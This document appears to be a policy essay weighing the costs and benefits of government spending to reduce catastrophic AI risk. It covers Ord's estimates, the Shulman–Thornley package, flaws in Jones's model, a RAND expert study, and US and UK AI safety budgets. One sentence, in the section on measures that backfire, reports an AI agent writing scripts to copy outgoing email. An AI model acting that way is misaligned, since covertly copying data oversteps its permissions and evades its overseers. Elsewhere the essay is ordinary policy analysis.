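1. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together they imply at least a 17% chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people or more. That is about 1.85% a decade, and it gives each American roughly a 1% chance of dying in one, ten times the risk from car accidents.
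2. A set of measures costing under $400 billion over ten years would lower the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. That cut would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. They are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces the benefit to $646 billion, which is still 1.6 times the cost.

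Most of these figures are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate more reasonable, and with those figures the benefits are over 20 times the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so a voter could support the measures out of self-interest.

The 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk is the weakest part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. That is plausible, since it would remove only about a twentieth of the risk they estimate, but it is a judgement that no trial has tested.

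The argument also gives less support for AI spending than its conclusion suggests. Someone who accepted every step could rank AI first and still spend most of the budget on pandemics. The itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which some $300 billion goes to pandemics and up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance. AI receives about 3% of the money, although it accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's figures.

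Since the 0.1-percentage-point cut is for the whole package, the AI measures need a separate test. At $646 billion per 0.1 points, spending $10 billion on them would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 0.0015 points, or 1 in 65,000. If AI poses a risk of about 1% a decade, as Ord's estimate implies, the measures would have to remove only 1/700 of that risk. If the true risk were a hundred times smaller, they would have to remove about 15% of it, which is a much stronger claim.

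An official who distrusted all forecasts of unprecedented disasters could still justify spending on pandemic measures. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost, even if a pandemic that killed billions were impossible. AI measures lack this justification, and the closest equivalent is work that also protects against ordinary cyber attacks.

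### Jones's estimate and a problem with it

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, compares AI risk with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in reduced economic activity to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many AI experts think the risk from AI is larger. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000).

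How much of that a government should actually spend depends on what the money achieves, so Jones builds a model with these assumptions:

| Assumption | Main case | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI kills everyone if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
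| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

In the main case, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is half as large, the best spending level falls to 8.3%. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best level averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in 65.1% of them. It was zero in 33.1%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. All of these results leave out the value of future generations.

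However, the figures look too high on Jones's own assumptions. In the main case, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and a full year's GDP removes half of that, a cut of 0.25 percentage points. That cut is worth $25,000 to each person but costs $85,000 per person. The first dollars spent achieve more than later ones in the model, but even the first would return less than a dollar. The March 2025 version seems to measure the value of a life in years of income but spending in ten-year blocks, which would make the benefit look ten times larger than it is. With both in the same unit, the main case would justify no spending.

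Jones's simpler rule of thumb still supports some spending. It multiplies three numbers: the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1% (he suggests at least 0.01%), the risk itself (1%) and the value of a life in years of consumption (180). The result is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8% of GDP. Dividing by ten for the same reason leaves about 0.18%, or about $50 billion a year. Two guesses about effectiveness therefore lead to very different answers, $50 billion a year and nothing, although both use the same 1% risk and the same value of a life. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

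In the worked example above, cutting every American's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points is worth $340 billion. Shulman and Thornley's package would achieve this for about $72 billion, while in Jones's main case it would cost about $1.2 trillion. The two papers' estimates of how much risk reduction money can buy differ by a factor of 16, which matters more here than any difference in their estimates of the danger.

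### Measures that fail and money with better uses

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism that extinction probabilities are unreliable applies even more strongly to estimates of risk reduction, because a reduction is the difference between two such probabilities. A cost-benefit test based on these estimates is also very easy to pass. In the worked example, a $10 million programme would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by 3 in a billion. No one could distinguish a reduction that small from zero, so almost any project labelled AI safety would qualify.

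Governments can't measure the final effect of AI spending, but they can't measure the final effect of one more safety inspector at a nuclear plant either. They check whether the inspector finds faults and whether the operator repairs them. They could judge AI spending in the same way, by checking whether a testing team finds dangerous behaviour before release and whether developers then fix it. That wouldn't produce a benefit-cost ratio, but it would show which work is useful.

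There is little evidence on which measures work. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures, describes their effectiveness and feasibility as largely unexplored. Measures can also backfire. OpenAI suspected that its safety training had done so when an agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email. If a programme had a 10% chance of cutting the risk by 0.01 points and a 5% chance of raising it by as much, the expected cut would be only 0.0005 points. If a cut of 0.01 points is worth $340 billion, that smaller cut is still worth $17 billion. The chance of failure alone therefore rarely defeats the argument for spending, but a serious chance of doing harm can.

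A harder objection is that the spending may displace something better. Passing a cost-benefit test shows that a measure is better than nothing, but a government with a fixed budget has to ask whether it is better than what it replaces. Health services often set a much stricter standard than transport departments. Shulman and Thornley calculate that at $100,000 for each year of healthy life, their 0.1-point cut would be worth $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers often cite, it would be worth about half the cost. If the package took money from treatments that met the $50,000 standard, it could lose more years of life than it saved.

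Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure dates from the 1990s and never had a principled basis, and that many of the individual measures would pass a cost-benefit test even at that level. They also think the true reduction in risk is nearer 0.5 percentage points, which would be enough to justify the whole package. The reply is fair, but it depends on the same uncertain number. The displacement objection is also stronger against large programmes than small ones. Spending a few hundred million dollars on AI safety wouldn't close many hospital wards, whereas spending 8% of GDP a year would mean cutting almost everything else.

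Some people would put AI's present harms first. Fraud, biased decisions and lost jobs have identifiable victims, and a government can find out within a year or two whether a measure against fraud has worked. In a March 2024 RAND newsletter, two researchers who study catastrophic risk expressed similar concerns. Benjamin Boudreaux feared incremental harms that worsen over time more than a sudden event, and Jonathan Welburn was most concerned with inequality.

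Comparing measures by the harm they prevent doesn't automatically favour either present or future harms. At a 7% discount rate, a life saved in ten years counts for about half as much as a life saved today, and an uncertain benefit counts for less than a certain one. But a small chance of losing millions of lives can still outweigh a large amount of fraud. Cost-benefit analysis is weaker on fairness, since it adds up gains and losses regardless of who they fall on. A government could reasonably spend more on present harms because they fall on people who had no say in the technology, as long as it defended that choice as a value judgement and didn't claim that the distant risk was small.

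### What slowing AI could cost

The drawbacks of a policy include any benefits it prevents. If AI would cure diseases, delaying it would mean that more people die of them. Jones (2025) examines this trade-off in slides from November, which describe a society choosing whether to develop AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone.

How much risk from AI people should accept depends on how much they value getting richer. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, they would accept a 33% chance of extinction. If the value of extra income falls faster than this as people get richer, they would accept 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates, even these more cautious people would accept about 25%, because the added risk of extinction would be offset by a lower risk of dying from other causes.

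This is a good argument against refusing a useful technology over a tiny risk. It doesn't justify ignoring the risk, because someone willing to accept a 25% risk would still spend a great deal to lower it to 20%. The model also compares developing AI with never developing it, a choice few governments face. They are more likely to consider a delay. Suppose, for illustration, that a one-year delay led to 50,000 more American deaths because cures arrived later. To break even, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.015 percentage points. The delay might be worthwhile if developers used it to fix known faults, but not if nothing else changed. Safety research and testing that run alongside development needn't cause any delay.

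### Which measures experts favour

Cost-benefit studies treat AI safety as something a government can buy, but many proposals concern rules and incentives. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND Delphi study of which such proposals might lead developers to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. In January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts on AI technology and policy assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds.

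The experts considered most of the categories uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and by the last round they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them. They thought the most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what were among the least promising. The experts also thought Congress and federal agencies were unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggest starting with steps that don't need the federal government, and with well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for faults.

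A minister should be careful about using these results as a list of what works. A weak but easy rule could outscore a strict one that would prevent a great deal of harm, because the experts didn't expect Congress to pass the strict one. Feasibility could be quite different in Britain, where the government usually controls the legislature. The group of experts was also small, at 24 people. The study doesn't estimate how much any measure would reduce the risk, so nobody can use its results in the calculations above.

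American politics has also changed since then. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced a bill on 10 November 2026 that would make developers submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. The Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The bill may still fail, since President Trump's executive order of June 2026 explicitly avoided compulsory approval. But the experts formed their view of what was feasible before the summer's break-ins and the election, so it needs updating.

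The measures they preferred would cost the government very little. Protecting researchers from lawsuits, for example, doesn't take money from flood defences, so a government could adopt several of these measures without deciding whether AI should rank above floods.

### What governments spend now

The main US government centre for testing AI systems, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a small budget compared with programmes for established risks.

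| US programme | Annual amount | Compared with the AI centre |
|---|---|---|
| AI testing centre, 2026 | $10 million | – |
| AI testing centre, requested for 2027 | $28 million | 2.8 times |
| All AI research and measurement at NIST, 2026 | $55 million | 5.5 times |
| Cyber defence agency, Senate proposal for 2027 | $2.68 billion | 268 times |
| Biosecurity, 2019 | $3 billion | 300 times |

The 2026 figures come from a letter to congressional budget leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, and the 2027 request comes from NIST (2026). The cyber figure is from MeriTalk, and the biosecurity figure is from Shulman and Thornley. The centre's budget is only part of the public money for AI safety, since other agencies also fund research, and developers pay for much of the work themselves. NIST describes the proposed increase as a way to speed up innovation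 and the worldwide adoption of American AI, so not all of it would go to safety. Much of the biosecurity and cyber spending also goes on routine protection that has little to do with catastrophes.

Even allowing for all that, the spending gap is large. It doesn't prove that AI gets too little, because a testing team costs less than a network of laboratories or a stockpile of vaccines. But returns usually fall as spending grows, so the gap makes it more likely that the next $10 million spent on AI would achieve something. Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with a danger that occurs only if two things go wrong, each with a 10% chance, for an overall risk of 1%. Halving one of those chances lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, and then halving the other lowers it by only 0.25. A field with little funding may not yet have taken its most effective measures.

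Britain is spending more on testing AI than it had planned. DSIT, the science department, had planned to give the AI Security Institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million, twice the planned annual amount. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £165 million for AI biosecurity, £154 million for cyber defences and £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade body techUK, puts the AI security package at more than £415 million.

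Britain's new funding pledges add to existing budgets, so they don't show how much it spends in total on AI compared with other risks. AI safety and cyber defence also overlap. Days before the Budget, governments and companies around the world took websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. An official could count the cost of preventing a repeat under either category.

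HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) argues that Britain will get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure and public services can withstand the threats. The government didn't present this spending as the result of a ranking, and its argument would support the same amount even if AI ranked well below a pandemic.

Government work on AI safety can be held back by more than a lack of money. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the American centre, whose budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Tripling its budget would do little for hospitals and power companies if they never saw its test results.
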